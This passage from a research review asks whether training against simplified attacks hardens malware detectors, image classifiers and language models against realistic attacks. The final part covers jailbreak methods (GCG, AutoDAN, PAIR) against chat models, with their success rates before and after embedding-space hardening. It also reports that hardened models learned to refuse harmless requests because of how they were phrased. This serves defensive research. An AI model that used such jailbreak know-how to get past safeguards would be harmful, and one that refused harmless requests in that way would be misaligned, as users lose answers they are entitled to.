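| Rbot | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Virut | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Windows malware (PGD) | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 |

Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that an unrealistic attack is useful for hardening if it moves examples in the same direction and about as far as the realistic attack, and changes the same features. In the botnet data, PGD and FENCE both made their largest change to the number of bytes sent from port 443, the standard port for encrypted web traffic. In the malware data, AIMED often changed features that describe imported functions, while MoEvA2 mostly changed byte frequencies.

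This hypothesis is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Text and botnet traffic have about the same cosine similarity, and the two text attacks are closer in aggressiveness than the attacks on Neris or Virut, so if these measures determined the outcome, text should have done at least as well. Some of the similarity in text may also be unavoidable, because Dyrmishi and colleagues measured it in the model's last hidden layer, where any successful attack has to move the sentence towards the other class.

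PGD was about a quarter as aggressive as FENCE on Neris and Virut, yet training against PGD gave complete protection. This may be because PGD stops as soon as it fools the detector. As training makes the detector harder to fool, PGD has to make larger changes, so its aggressiveness against the original detector understates how large those changes become.

The malware figures also have problems. PGD and both versions of MoEvA2 have the same average cosine similarity to AIMED (0.39) and the same standard deviation (0.17), although PGD changed nearly every feature and MoEvA2 only a few. This would make sense if the calculation compared the attacked feature lists instead of the changes each attack made. All three attacks barely move the original, so their lists would be almost identical and about equally similar to AIMED's. The paper's definition fits either calculation. If it did compare the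 lists, 0.39 is weak evidence about the direction of the unrealistic attacks.

The average of 42.26 for AIMED may not describe a typical file either. The paper lists a standard deviation of 0 for AIMED and 629.34 for MoEvA2, whose average is only 0.02. These entries look misplaced. If 629.34 belongs to AIMED, a few extreme files could account for most of its average. Extreme values can arise when a malicious program has an almost identical benign neighbour, because the formula then divides by a very small distance. A median would show whether AIMED is usually this aggressive.

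### Other explanations for the difference

A simpler explanation for the botnet result may be that, during hardening, PGD could produce every attack that FENCE could. Both had the same L2 limit of 12, and PGD could change every feature that FENCE could, without having to keep the features consistent. For the test, Dyrmishi and colleagues increased the number of steps from 5 to 100 but report no change to the limit. Having FENCE's attacks within PGD's range makes the result much less surprising but doesn't guarantee it, because PGD's search could still have missed the worst attacks.

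Like PGD, FENCE follows gradients through the feature space. Its feature vectors can be converted back into traffic, but it is still much closer to PGD than a genetic search over Windows programs is.

In the malware experiment, the attacks had no common size limit. Raising PGD's limit above 0.1 didn't increase the size of its largest changes, which remained much smaller than AIMED's. This would be expected if PGD again stopped at its first success. Tong and colleagues' simplified attacker continues after the detector has classified the file as benign. A version of PGD that did the same would be a fairer comparison for AIMED.

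Dyrmishi and colleagues also ran PGD against a different model, a neural network trained on the same data, because a random forest has no useful gradients. Examples that fool the network may not fool the forest. The examples barely differ from the original malware, so retraining the forest on them may have been little different from adding copies of malware already in its training data.

Training also differed between the domains. The botnet detectors were trained on new attacks throughout, while the malware detector was retrained once on a single batch. In *From Testing to Defenses* (2025), a blog post about the study, Dyrmishi cautions that each domain had only one type of model, one hardening method and one set of features, so the results may not hold for others.

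We therefore can't tell how much of the malware result is due to realism. We could find out by hardening the same forest on unrealistic changes as large as AIMED's, and separately on realistic changes as small as PGD's. If the large unrealistic changes worked, the problem with PGD's changes would be their size. If they failed and the small realistic ones worked, realism would be a much better explanation.

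### Android malware: it depends on the features

Bostani and colleagues varied several factors that the earlier study held fixed. They trained more than 1,000 Android malware detectors, including neural networks, decision trees and linear classifiers. Some used 10,000 features from DREBIN, a large set in which most entries are zero for any given app. Others used RAMDA, a compact set of 379 features.

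Bostani and colleagues used PGD and JSMA as their unrealistic attacks. JSMA uses gradients to find the most influential features. Of their realistic attacks, PK-Greedy has full information about the detector, while EvadeDroid has none about its inner workings. Both attacks in each comparison could change the same number of features, which avoids one weakness of the Windows experiment. To save time, the researchers worked out in advance how each real edit affects the features, then applied these effects to the feature lists.

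The table shows how much robust accuracy neural networks gained from hardening. Only rows with the same features and limit are directly comparable.

| Features | Limit on changed features | Hardened on | Gain against PK-Greedy | Gain against EvadeDroid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 50 | JSMA (unrealistic) | 59.3 | 48.4 |
| DREBIN | 50 | PK-Greedy | 63.6 | 0.3 |
| DREBIN | 80 | JSMA (unrealistic) | 36.3 | 50.9 |
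| DREBIN | 80 | EvadeDroid | 0.0 | 17.7 |
| RAMDA | 90 | JSMA (unrealistic) | 47.8 | 61.0 |
| RAMDA | 90 | PK-Greedy | 63.2 | 31.0 |
| RAMDA | 50 | JSMA (unrealistic) | 51.2 | 65.4 |
| RAMDA | 50 | EvadeDroid | 86.0 | 84.8 |

With DREBIN features, hardening on PK-Greedy protected against PK-Greedy and almost nothing else, much as hardening on EvadeML did for some PDF detectors. Hardening on JSMA protected against both realistic attacks, and worked much better against EvadeDroid than hardening on EvadeDroid itself. With RAMDA features, hardening on EvadeDroid worked best against both attacks. These results therefore don't support a general rule that malware detectors need realistic training examples.

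Bostani and colleagues suggest that a search without gradients can explore a small feature space more fully, while gradients keep leading to the same weak points. They also counted how often each feature changed during hardening and during the later attacks. In the networks they examined that used RAMDA features, the most frequently changed features overlapped in the two stages. This supports the part of Dyrmishi and colleagues' explanation about changing the same features.

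The effect of hardening also depends on the type of detector. For a linear classifier with DREBIN features, hardening on JSMA gained only 0.4 points against PK-Greedy, while hardening on PGD gained 46.1. But hardening on PGD also lowered the classifier's F1 score on ordinary apps from 86.1% to 72.6%. F1 combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Hardening on PK-Greedy left F1 at 85.1% but gained only 9.7 points. The neural networks lost little or nothing on ordinary apps, whichever attack they trained on.

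Bostani and colleagues also found that neural networks often became more robust when unrealistic attacks made up a larger share of the training malware. Dyrmishi and colleagues had concluded that if unrealistic examples don't help in small numbers, they won't help in larger numbers either. The Android results show that quantity can matter once an attack is useful, but they don't refute that conclusion, because JSMA already helped in smaller numbers.

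Individual figures from the Android study should be read with some caution. Because training took more than six months, Bostani and colleagues fixed the random seeds and did not repeat each run. In one series, a decision tree hardened on PGD had a robust accuracy of 58.1% with a limit of 50 changed features, 18.8% with a limit of 55, and 49.2% with a limit of 60. Given such jumps, a different seed might have changed some of the comparisons. The contrast between 48.4 and 0.3 is large, but it also comes from one pair of trained models.

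### A commercial antivirus model

Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *How to Train your Antivirus*, got a result much closer to the original one for Windows malware. They studied a model from a commercial antivirus product that reads a report of what a program did in a sandbox, such as the files it opened and the commands it ran. Their attacker could add entries to any part of the report and replace most kinds of entry, but could not remove any, because removing behaviour might require rewriting the program.

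They trained a program by trial and error to choose edits that evade the model, then retrained the model on the results. After 15 rounds, they trained a new attacker from scratch to see whether any weaknesses remained. With up to 1,000 edits per report, attacks succeeded 73.8% of the time against the original model, 72.2% after hardening with gradients, and 0% after hardening with permitted edits. With up to 2,000 edits, the rates were 80.2%, 71.8% and 1.6%, in the same order. Accuracy on ordinary programs stayed at about 99%.

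The experiment confirms that gradient attacks can be poor training material for malware detectors. But the winning method trained the detector on every kind of edit the attacker was allowed to make in the test, so the experiment doesn't show how well the detector would work against an attacker who rewrites the program and removes suspicious behaviour.

The attacks were also less realistic than they appear in the comparison. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues edited the reports directly and checked by hand on a few programs that such edits were possible. They estimate that building and running a new program for every edit would have taken about seven years instead of 45 hours. An attacker can therefore sometimes train a realistic attack without building real files, if someone has worked out which feature changes real files could produce.

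They also prove that a model resists a given set of edits with probability $p$ exactly when the best possible attacker succeeds with probability $1-p$. This precisely defines the robustness they want, but the measured 0% doesn't prove that a model has it, because the trained attacker may not be the best possible one.

Training on unrealistic attacks has worked better for some other malware detectors. In *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, Lucas, Pai and colleagues studied detectors that read a program's raw bytes. According to Bostani and colleagues, Lucas, Pai and colleagues found that training on unrealistic attacks can protect these detectors adequately, but with a significant loss of accuracy on ordinary files.

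### Choosing between detectors

Even if an unrealistic attack is useful for hardening, it may be a poor way to choose between detectors. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) compared more than 200 models on five kinds of tabular data (rows of named measurements). It measured robustness to attacks that followed the rules linking the features and to attacks that ignored them. For models with ordinary training, it found no relationship between the two results.

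When Simonetto and colleagues combined hardening with additional synthetic training data, three of the five types of neural network then showed a linear relationship between the two kinds of robustness. For the other two, the unconstrained attack was still not a reliable guide.

TabularBench also includes botnet traffic, where the effect of hardening depended heavily on the type of neural network. Hardening raised VIME's robust accuracy from 40.8% to 94.0%. TabNet's robust accuracy only rose from 0% to 0.2%, and its accuracy on unmodified traffic fell from 96.0% to 0.2%. Hardening therefore can't be expected to work for every botnet detector, despite Dyrmishi and colleagues' perfect scores for botnet traffic.

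The benchmark also includes the Windows malware data from Dyrmishi and colleagues, but its results can't confirm or refute their finding, because all five types of network kept a robust accuracy of at least 93% even without hardening, so hardening could improve little. The benchmark's attack combines a constrained gradient attack with MoEvA2 and is less realistic than AIMED, which evaded the unhardened random forest on almost a quarter of the files. The models differ, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but high robustness in the benchmark is not evidence that a detector would resist AIMED.

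## Images: small pixel changes against physical and unforeseen attacks

An attacker who uploads a digital picture can set its pixels directly, as the simplified attack model assumes. But many attackers don't edit the picture. Someone who wants a camera to misread a stop sign has to change the sign, and a sticker changes a few pixels completely instead of all of them slightly.

The experiments from 2019 to 2023 that compared these kinds of attack used networks that sort images into fixed categories. Their figures may not hold for current vision-language models, which give written answers to questions about images.

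### Why small changes became the standard

An adversarial example, in the broadest sense, is any input designed to produce a wrong answer. A person has to look at an altered image to know whether the answer is wrong, and training one model to resist attacks can produce millions of these images. If a size limit keeps every change too small to alter what the picture shows, the original label stays correct and a computer can count the errors without human review. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) traces this practice to the MNIST digits, whose simplicity prompted the first work on such limits.

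Shared test cases reinforced the focus on L∞ attacks. According to *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of defended models, researchers commonly tested new L∞ attacks on the same few published networks, so often that some attacks may have become specialized to those networks.

The limit on pixel changes excludes most of what happens in front of a camera. Stickers, printed glasses and patches can change a small area by any amount. Snow, fog and blur can change most of the picture by more than the limit allows. Geometric distortions move pixels instead of recolouring them.

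### Glasses, stickers and patches

*Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik, 2019) tests whether hardening on the simplified attack protects against realistic ones, as the PDF experiments did for malware. It uses three well-known physical attacks: a pattern printed on the frames of a pair of glasses to fool face recognition, stickers placed on a stop sign, and the adversarial patch, a printed square that an attacker can place on any object.

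All three attacks can change only the pixels inside a mask. If $M$ is 1 for those pixels and 0 elsewhere, the attacker looks for

$$\max_{\delta} \; L(f(x + M\delta),\, y)$$

where $f$ is the classifier and $L$ its error. There is no limit on the size of the change inside the mask, apart from the range of colours.

Wu and colleagues tested two standard defences, adversarial training and randomized smoothing. The adversarial training used PGD under an L∞ limit, and one version started with a small limit and repeatedly doubled it. Randomized smoothing classified 1,000 noisy copies of each image and returned the most common answer.

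The face recognition network had to tell ten people apart and got 98.9% of ordinary photographs right. Against strong versions of the glasses attack, the best PGD-hardened network had robust accuracy below 40%, and it recognised fewer than 70% of ordinary photographs. Smoothing did worse, with robust accuracy below 20% and often close to zero.

The table gives the results for traffic signs. The last two rows are for a defence that Wu and colleagues developed themselves.

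| Defence | Accuracy on ordinary signs | Robust accuracy against stickers on stop signs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7% | 25% |
| Hardened on small changes | 97.0% | 42.5% |
| Randomized smoothing | 98.2% | 62.5% |
| Hardened on rectangles, full search | 92.5% | 90.5% |
| Hardened on rectangles, faster search | 95.8% | 84% |

The sticker test used only 40 stop signs, so hardening on small changes saved seven more signs than no defence at all.

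The effect of this hardening against patches depended on the dataset. Hardening on small changes raised robust accuracy from 58.6% to 70.2% when a patch covered 10% of a traffic sign image, but the same kind of hardening lowered it from 41.2% to 34.4% when a patch covered 10% of a face image. The drop on faces was much larger with a patch half that size, from 80.7% to 48.3%.

The best hardened sign network had learned to resist small pixel changes, so failed training doesn't explain why hardening didn't help much against stickers. When Wu and colleagues tested it against L∞ changes of up to 8 on the usual colour scale of 0 to 255, it kept 86.8% robust accuracy, compared with 24.7% for the undefended network.

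### A rectangle instead of a ball

The new defence used a different simplified attacker, who places one rectangle anywhere in the image and fills it with any pattern of strong noise. The rectangle covers about 10% of a face image or 5% of a sign image. To find the worst one, the procedure is:

1. Slide a plain grey rectangle across the image and record the classifier's error at each position.
2. Keep the position with the largest error.
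3. Run PGD on the pixels inside the rectangle only.

Trying every position is slow, so the faster version uses gradients to select the 30 most promising positions for a face, or 10 for a sign, and tries only those.

The rectangle attacker is about as abstract as the L∞ attacker. Glasses aren't rectangular, and the stop-sign attack uses several small stickers in different places, so the rectangle model probably doesn't include either attack. But it does describe the constraint that the real attackers share. They want to avoid suspicion, which limits how much of the object they can cover but hardly limits the colours they use. On a small sign image, the L∞ attacker with a limit of 16 can change all 3,072 colour values by up to 16 each, while the rectangle attacker can change only 147 of them, but by up to 127.5 each.

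Because the attacker also picks the rectangle's position, a network hardened this way can't rely on any one part of the image. It has to recognise a stop sign when the rectangle hides the most useful letter, and a face when it hides the eyes. This may be why the hardened networks also resisted the other mask shapes that Wu and colleagues tried, which were a group of triangles and a circle, one large triangle, and a heart that covered 8% of the face.

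The size of the covered area mattered more. On faces, a network trained to resist 100-by-50-pixel rectangles, which covered 10% of the image, kept 97.2% robust accuracy against patches covering 15%, 81.2% at 20%, and only 24.2% at 25%. The protection extended to patches somewhat larger than those used in training, then dropped sharply.

Hardening on rectangles also did little against the attacks in the old model. On faces, an L∞ change of 4 reduced robust accuracy to between 0.4% and 3.4%, about the same as with no defence. On signs, the hardening helped a little. So the rectangle is a better model of attacks that cover part of an object, but not a more general model of attacks on images.

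The 90.5% in the table is also the best result from sixteen combinations of rectangle shape, search method and number of PGD steps that Wu and colleagues tried on the stop signs. The worst combination had a robust accuracy of 71%. With 40 test images, some of that spread is chance. But even the worst combination did better than the best smoothed network, so the advantage doesn't depend on choosing the best combination.

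### How physical the attacks were

Wu and colleagues drew all three attacks onto digital images, without printing a sticker or having anyone wear the glasses, and they call the attacks "physically realizable" for that reason. They argue that their results are a lower bound on robustness to physical attacks, because a printed attack also has to work despite changes of angle and the limits of a printer.

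That is reasonable if everything else stays the same. A printed sticker can reproduce at most what the simulation allows. But real cameras also photograph signs in rain and at dusk, when the network may be less accurate even without stickers, and the 40 test images don't cover attacks in those conditions. The simulated attackers also had to use fixed masks. For the stop signs, Wu and colleagues took the mask from the original sticker attack, which its designers had developed for an undefended network. An attacker who studied the hardened network might put the stickers somewhere else. Hardening on rectangles in the worst position should help against this, but the stop-sign test doesn't measure whether it does.

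### Choosing attacks that the defender hasn't seen

Defenders can train on sticker-like attacks if they expect stickers, but they often don't know what kind of attack to expect. For example, advertisers have altered the pixels of their ads to get past ad blockers trained on the previous generation of ads. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) therefore introduces a benchmark of attacks that defenders agree not to train on.

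Kang and colleagues held out six attacks. One makes L1 changes, and another, called Elastic, warps the image. JPEG alters the image in its compressed form, while Fog, Snow and Gabor cover it with simulated fog, snowflakes or a striped noise pattern. The attacker uses gradients to adjust details such as the brightness and direction of the snowflakes. Kang and colleagues selected attacks that look different from one another, run quickly and work on any photograph. These practical criteria don't reflect how often anyone uses such attacks.

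Attack strengths had to be chosen as carefully as attack types. A network hardened against L2 changes seemed to resist Elastic well when the warping was slight, but failed when it was stronger. Kang and colleagues therefore tested every attack at six strengths. A network hardened against a given attack could handle the weakest version almost perfectly. The strongest version either brought that network below 25% accuracy or produced images that confused people.

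The score for attack $A$ compares the tested network with specialists:

$$\text{score}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{Acc}(A,\epsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{Best}(A,\epsilon_k)}$$

$\text{Acc}$ is the tested network's accuracy at strength $\epsilon_k$, and $\text{Best}$ is the highest accuracy that any network reached after hardening on $A$. A score of 40 means the tested network classified 40% as many images correctly as the best networks hardened on $A$.

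In 2023 Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark under the same title, with nineteen attacks. They selected eight for the main score because they were varied and worked on networks of all sizes, and left the other eleven, including Fog and Blur, for defenders to use in tuning. They also tested whether people could still recognise the attacked images, and human raters identified 91.2% of them, compared with 95.4% of unmodified images. Raters identified only 80.2% of the images attacked with Glitch, which greys out the image and shifts its colours in horizontal bars, so Glitch partly measures damage to the picture itself.

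### How well Lp robustness predicted the rest

Kang and colleagues hardened networks on a set of 100 image categories. The last column is the average over the six held-out attacks.

| Training | Accuracy on ordinary images | Score against L∞ | Score against held-out attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L∞, limit 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L∞, limit 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
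| L∞, limit 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, limit 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| L∞ limit 8 and L2 limit 2,400 | 76.5% | 80.0 | 50.8 |

Every kind of hardening helped against attacks it did not include. Even the lowest-scoring hardened network in the table scored more than twice as high as the undefended one. The small-change threat model was therefore useful for training.

The usual L∞ test was less reliable for choosing between networks. Raising the L∞ limit from 4 to 16 improved a network's result on that test but made it worse against the held-out attacks, so choosing the network with the best L∞ result would have been a mistake.

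The problem was specific to L∞. Kang and colleagues give figures for six L∞-hardened networks and six L2-hardened ones, from which a rank correlation can be calculated (1 means that two rankings agree perfectly, and 0 that they are unrelated):

| Test used for ranking | Agreement with held-out ranking, L∞-hardened networks | Agreement with held-out ranking, L2-hardened networks |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 0.31 | 0.94 |
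| L2 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

Each group has only six networks, and all the networks share one design. Still, the L2 test would have been a much better guide than the more common L∞ test.

Kaufmann and colleagues compared networks of many designs and found that hardened networks with higher Lp robustness also tended to be more robust to held-out attacks. This pattern did not extend to networks without hardening. ConvNeXt-V2-large, a modern network with ordinary training, had 0% accuracy under a small L∞ attack but averaged 19.2% against the eight held-out attacks. An older ResNet-50 hardened on L∞ changes had 38.9% accuracy under the same L∞ attack but averaged only 10.0% against the held-out ones, compared with 1.6% without hardening. The two networks differ in design, size and training data, so the comparison doesn't show that hardening is useless.

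DINOv2, a large network trained on unlabelled images, had the highest average, 27.7%. It also appeared to keep 15.3% accuracy against the L∞ attack, which is odd for a network that nobody had hardened. That accuracy fell to 0% when Kaufmann and colleagues replaced PGD with a stronger set of attacks. The benchmark's own attacks also use PGD, so DINOv2's average might fall too with a better search method.

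Hardening the ResNet-50 on L2 changes helped against snow and fog only when the attack settings were optimized against the network. It raised average accuracy from 1.6% to 13.9% in that case, but lowered it from 55.2% to 43.2% when the settings were picked at random. A carmaker worried about real snowfall and one worried about someone projecting snow onto a sign would therefore choose different networks.

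### Which training extended best

Kang and colleagues recommended L2 hardening as the baseline to beat. Adding L∞ changes to it doubled the computation and raised the held-out score from 50.7 to at most 50.9. The specialists all scored above 80, so there is a lot of room for improvement.

Later methods did better on CIFAR-10, the small-photograph dataset. Kaufmann and colleagues measured these averages against their eight attacks:

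| Training | Accuracy on ordinary images | Average accuracy against held-out attacks |
|---|---|---|
| L∞, limit 8/255 | 86.1% | 41.5% |
| L2, limit 1 | 82.3% | 45.8% |
| L∞, limit 8/255, with PixMix | 87.1% | 47.4% |
| Meta Noise Generation | 88.9% | 51.1% |
| L2, limit 0.5, with 50 million generated images | 95.2% | 51.2% |
| L∞, limit 4/255, with 50 million generated images | 92.4% | 51.5% |

PixMix blends other pictures into the training images. Meta Noise Generation trains a second network to generate the changes used in hardening, so that the classifier resists L1, L2 and L∞ attacks together. Both protected against unforeseen attacks better than plain hardening did. But plain hardening with a thousand times as much training data did about as well as Meta Noise Generation and was more accurate on ordinary images. With that much data, hardening against L2 attacks also lost its advantage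 over hardening against L∞ attacks.

On larger photographs, perceptual adversarial training did slightly better than L2 hardening, at 26.2% against 25.0%. It limits how different the changed image can look to a person, as estimated from a network's internal features. Adding the penalty on source variation described earlier raised the average to 29.5%, but lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 75.0% to 69.4%.

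*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 networks against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. Like Kang and colleagues, it compared each result with that of a network hardened on that exact attack. Meta Noise Generation with extra data had the best average score, 67.8 out of 100. L2 hardening with a million synthetic images came second with 65.4, although the attacks it had trained on made up less than 3% of the test.

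A network's average score can hide a complete failure against one attack. When Dai and colleagues scored each network by its worst attack, the best score was 3.3. A network with that score gets fewer images right than random guessing, which would be correct 10% of the time on CIFAR-10. Attacks that move pixels around were the hardest to defend against. The best score against one of them, Elastic, was 38.5, while a specialist would score about 100.

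As perceptual training went on, the average score rose but the worst-case score fell, because the networks became less able to handle the Elastic attack. Larger networks also tended to do worse than smaller ones on attacks outside their training, although earlier work had found that size helps against known Lp attacks. A defender might accept these networks for their average score if attackers use a mixture of methods, but has little reason to if an attacker can look for the weakest point.

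None of Kang and colleagues' six attacks or the nine in *MultiRobustBench* uses a sticker or a patch, so their rankings can't show which of these networks would resist the attacks that Wu and colleagues studied.

### When a network ignores changes that matter

Allowing larger pixel changes makes a threat model cover more attacks, but networks trained against those changes can learn to ignore ones that alter what an image shows. Tramèr and colleagues turned an MNIST image of a 3 into a 5 by changing only 20 pixels. People saw a 5, but hardened networks still classified it as a 3 because they had been trained to ignore changes of that size. Tramèr and colleagues call this excessive invariance.

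Let $\mathcal{O}(x)$ be the class that people see in image $x$, whose original class is $y$. The smallest change that gives the image a different class has size

$$\epsilon^*(x) = \min \{\, \|\Delta\| : \mathcal{O}(x+\Delta) \text{ is a class other than } y \,\}$$

A network that gives the same answer for all changes up to a limit above $\epsilon^*(x)$ must be wrong about some of them. If the limit is lower, larger changes that people would ignore may still fool the network. Avoiding both errors requires a distance measure that agrees with human judgement about which images belong together. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly.

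They tested this on 40 people. A program searched for ways to alter a digit's class without changing any pixel by more than 0.4 (an L∞ limit), where 1 is the difference between black and white. Its edits changed what people saw in 37 of 100 images. One of the researchers then edited 50 images by hand within the same limit, which changed what people saw in 88% of them.

One network's designers had proved that it would give the original label on at least 87% of test images, whatever change an attacker made within the limit of 0.4. It gave the original label on 96% of the program's 100 images, but agreed with the people on only 63%. On the hand-edited images it agreed with them on 12%, about as often as guessing would. The proof is correct, but it guarantees only that the network keeps the original label, which is the wrong answer when the change has turned the image into a different digit.

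Even networks hardened with limits well below 0.4, at less than 0.1, were more prone to this error than an undefended network, and the error became more common as the limit rose. This is a conflict between resisting attacks and noticing real changes, whereas the theorem describes a conflict between resisting one kind of attack and resisting another.

It also restricts the containment argument, which assumes that the original label stays correct throughout the simplified attacker's set. A defender can always enlarge the set until it includes the real attacks, but if the larger set also includes images of something else, the guarantee means that the model will mislabel those images.

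MNIST is unusual because networks can learn to resist very large changes to its digits. The usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255 is less than a tenth of the 0.4 used on MNIST, but some defences have aimed for 32/255. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled people about CIFAR-10 images. Tramèr and colleagues also replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple in a larger photograph using an L2 change of 19. Random noise of the same size was invisible.

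Rotating and shifting the digits during hardening reduced the problem because it made the networks rely more on shape. Networks hardened with large limits still agreed with people less often than an undefended network did.

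## Language models: attacks on internal representations as stand-ins

An attacker who uploads a picture can set its pixels, but a chatbot user can choose only words, which the model converts into numbers the user can't edit. Researchers still harden and test language models with simulated attackers who change these internal numbers directly. These simulated attacks mostly stand in for jailbreaks.

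### From words to vectors

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, it looks up a list of up to several thousand numbers, a vector called the token's embedding. A series of layers then transforms these vectors into intermediate results called activations. The model's weights are the adjustable numbers that determine how each layer transforms the vectors.

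The vocabulary is fixed, so a user can produce only the embeddings of existing tokens. The simplified attacker can move an embedding to any nearby point, though most of those points don't correspond to any text. This lets the attacker use gradients to move the embedding slightly in whichever direction makes a harmful answer more likely. A search for an effective text attack has to try many candidates because a token can't change by a small amount.

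Training a model against embedding attacks takes much less computing than training it against text attacks. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) compared embedding attacks with R2D2, an earlier method that trains a model against text attacks. R2D2 needed 2,570 passes through the model to produce one attacked example, while the embedding attack needed 20. Over a whole training run, R2D2 used at least 299 times as many passes.

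If $x$ is the list of embeddings for a request and $\delta_i$ is the change to token $i$, the simplified attacker can produce

$$S(x) = \{\, x+\delta \;:\; \|\delta_i\|_2 \le \epsilon \ \text{for every token } i \,\}$$

Xhonneux and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to between 5% and 30% of the average size of a token's embedding, depending on the model.

This set does not contain the real attacks, because many jailbreaks add words to a request and the simplified attacker can't add tokens. Without the limit $\epsilon$, the attacker could imitate any text of the same length, but then no defence would pass the test. Xhonneux and colleagues broke all their hardened models with unlimited attacks. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that embedding attacks essentially always succeeded against every defence it tested, unless the attacks were restricted. Containment therefore can't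 provide a guarantee, and only experiments can show whether the limited attacker is useful.

### Hardening with continuous changes

Xhonneux and colleagues train on triples of a harmful request $x$, a refusal $y$ and a harmful answer $\hat{y}$. The simulated attacker looks for the change $\delta$ that makes the harmful answer most likely. The trainer then adjusts the model $f_\theta$ to minimize

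$$-\log f_\theta(y \mid x+\delta) \;+\; \log f_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x+\delta) \;-\; \log f_\theta(y_u \mid x_u)$$

The first term rewards refusing the attacked request, and the second penalizes the harmful answer. The third uses ordinary conversations, with prompts $x_u$ and answers $y_u$, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything. This method is called CAT. Its variant CAPO drops the ordinary conversations and instead discourages the model from moving too far from its original behaviour.

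The table shows how often three text attacks succeeded before and after hardening. GCG adds text to a request, while AutoDAN and PAIR produce more varied prompts. MT-Bench gives a score out of 10 for the quality of a model's answers to ordinary questions.

| Model and method | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, CAT | 70% → 5% | 12.5% → 5% | 27.5% → 15% | 5.76 → 4.64 |
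| Phi-3-Mini, CAT | 25% → 5% | 12.5% → 2.5% | 40% → 40% | 8.14 → 7.39 |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAPO | 25% → 0% | 12.5% → 0% | 40% → 0% | 8.14 → 7.53 |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 87.5% → 17.5% | 65% → 0% | 90% → 77.5% | 6.74 → 5.81 |
| Zephyr-7B, CAT | 75% → 5% | 60% → 0% | 87.5% → 10% | 7.28 → 5.51 |
| Llama 2 7B, CAT | 42.5% → 5% | 10% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 6.27 → 6.04 |

The paper's results table labels the Zephyr model CAPO, but its text and training settings describe it as CAT. Each test used only 40 harmful requests, so one request changes the result by 2.5 percentage points.

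The protection came from the simulated attacks, not from the extra training alone. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma and Phi-3-Mini without them, GCG's success rate changed by only 2.5 points. A model can therefore learn to resist some text attacks by training on inputs that don't correspond to any text.

The training made GCG much less successful against every model, but PAIR still succeeded on 77.5% of requests to the hardened Mistral-7B and was as successful as before against Phi-3-Mini with CAT.

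R2D2 trains on real text attacks instead of attacks on internal representations. Its Zephyr model resisted GCG completely, but PAIR succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 10% for the Zephyr model that Xhonneux and colleagues hardened. As with PDF malware, training on a realistic attack protected well against that attack and poorly against another. The comparison is imperfect because R2D2 started from a base model and trained for longer, while the other method started from a model that already followed instructions.

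### The cost in refusals

Standard tests understated the loss of usefulness. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, hardening with CAT lowered scores by only 0.2 to 3.6 points. But the usual version of MMLU doesn't present the questions as a conversation, and these models learned to refuse in conversation. When Xhonneux and colleagues asked 5,700 MMLU questions in the conversational format, the original Zephyr refused none, their hardened version refused 217, and R2D2 refused 308.

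They also wrote 40 harmless requests in the same grammatical style as the harmful ones. R2D2 answered only 42.5% of them. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?", so it had partly learned to refuse requests based on their phrasing instead of their harmfulness. Phi-3-Mini answered 65% after CAT and 90% after CAPO. The other CAT models answered at least 95%.

### Does the simulated attack predict the text attack?

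Xhonneux and colleagues also compared embedding attacks with GCG across several versions of Gemma. Versions that were more robust to one were also more robust to the other, with a linear correlation of 0.99. However, the reported p-value of 0.0075 is consistent with a sample of only four models, and all four were the same model with different training settings. The result supports using embedding attacks to tune a defence against GCG, but it's weak evidence for any wider use.

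*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) partly explains the link. For a simplified kind of language model, it proves an upper bound on the error under attacks on the original input. The bound falls as the simulated attacker's limit in embedding space rises, so training against a stronger simulated attacker gives a better guarantee. The proof doesn't cover full-size models, which are much more complicated.

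### What continuous training misses

*MIXAT* (2025) tested continuous hardening on models with up to 32 billion parameters and against more attacks. It tried each harmful request in its plain form and with six text attacks. The table gives the share of 40 requests for which at least one attempt succeeded. The last column shows results for the paper's own method, which rewords harmful requests during training, then applies embedding changes to the reworded versions.

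| Model | Not hardened | Embedding changes only (CAT) | Reworded requests only | Embedding changes on reworded requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 100% | 67.5% | 77.5% | 15% |
| Llama 3 8B | 90% | 82.5% | 70% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 92.5% | 85% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100% | 82.5% | 100% | 7.5% |

Continuous hardening looks much worse here than in Xhonneux and colleagues' results, because an attacker who can try every attack needs only one to work, and PAIR often still does. On Qwen2.5-32B, continuous hardening reduced the success rate of GCG from 70% to 12.5% and that of a set of human-written jailbreaks from 100% to 0%, but it reduced PAIR's only from 97.5% to 65%. On Llama 3 8B, PAIR's success rate rose from 67.5% to 70%, a difference of one request.

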